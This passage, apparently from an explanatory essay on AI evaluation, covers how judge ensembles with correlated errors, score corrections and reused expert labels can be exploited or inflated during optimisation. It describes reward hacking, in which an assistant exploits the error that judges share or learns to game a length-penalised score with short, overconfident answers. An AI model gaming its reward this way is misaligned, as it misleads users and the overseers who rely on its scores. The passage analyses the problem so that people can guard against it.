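Averaging several judges is a popular way to make a proxy harder to exploit. If two judges each have a correlation of 0.70 with the target and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.81 with the target. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average's correlation with the target is only 0.72. Optimisation then favours answers that exploit the error the judges share. In the chatbot experiment, Liu and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models raised the true reward only slightly above the base policy's, and that it did worse than robust training in the worst case.

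A correction can become a target in the same way. The company could subtract a point from the judge's accuracy score for every answer longer than 150 words. That might bring the current scores closer to the experts' marks, but an assistant trained on the corrected score could learn to keep its answers within 150 words and fill them with confident claims. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because the system optimises it directly. The system would optimise the corrected score directly too, so the company would still need expert marks that play no part in the reward.

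### Reference labels that wear out

Those expert marks also become less useful as a check when the company uses them to choose between versions. Suppose it tries 20 equally good versions of the assistant, and the experts' average mark for each has an independent standard error of 0.10 points. The version with the highest marks will, on average, appear 0.19 points better than the average version, because the company has selected the one with the luckiest marks. On average, a new set of answers and marks would show no improvement.

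RubricForge may contain a small example of selection inflating a validation result. The chosen rubric got 20 of the 26 validation cases right, compared with 17 for the generic rubric, an improvement of 11.5 percentage points. On the 62 test cases, the improvement was 4.8 points. The samples are too small to prove that selection caused the difference, but selection would produce a smaller improvement on the test cases.

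The ImageNet study is evidence that reusing a test set can do little harm. Researchers had used the old test photographs for years to choose between models, yet the models that did best on the old photographs also did best on new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the lower scores on the new photographs probably came from their being slightly harder, not from repeated use of the old set. The old set's size may be one reason. With 50,000 photographs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, so the highest score among 1,000 equally good models would be only about 0.6 points above their true accuracy. A company with 50 marked answers lacks this protection, so it should keep a second set for the final release decision and replace that set once it has influenced a few choices.
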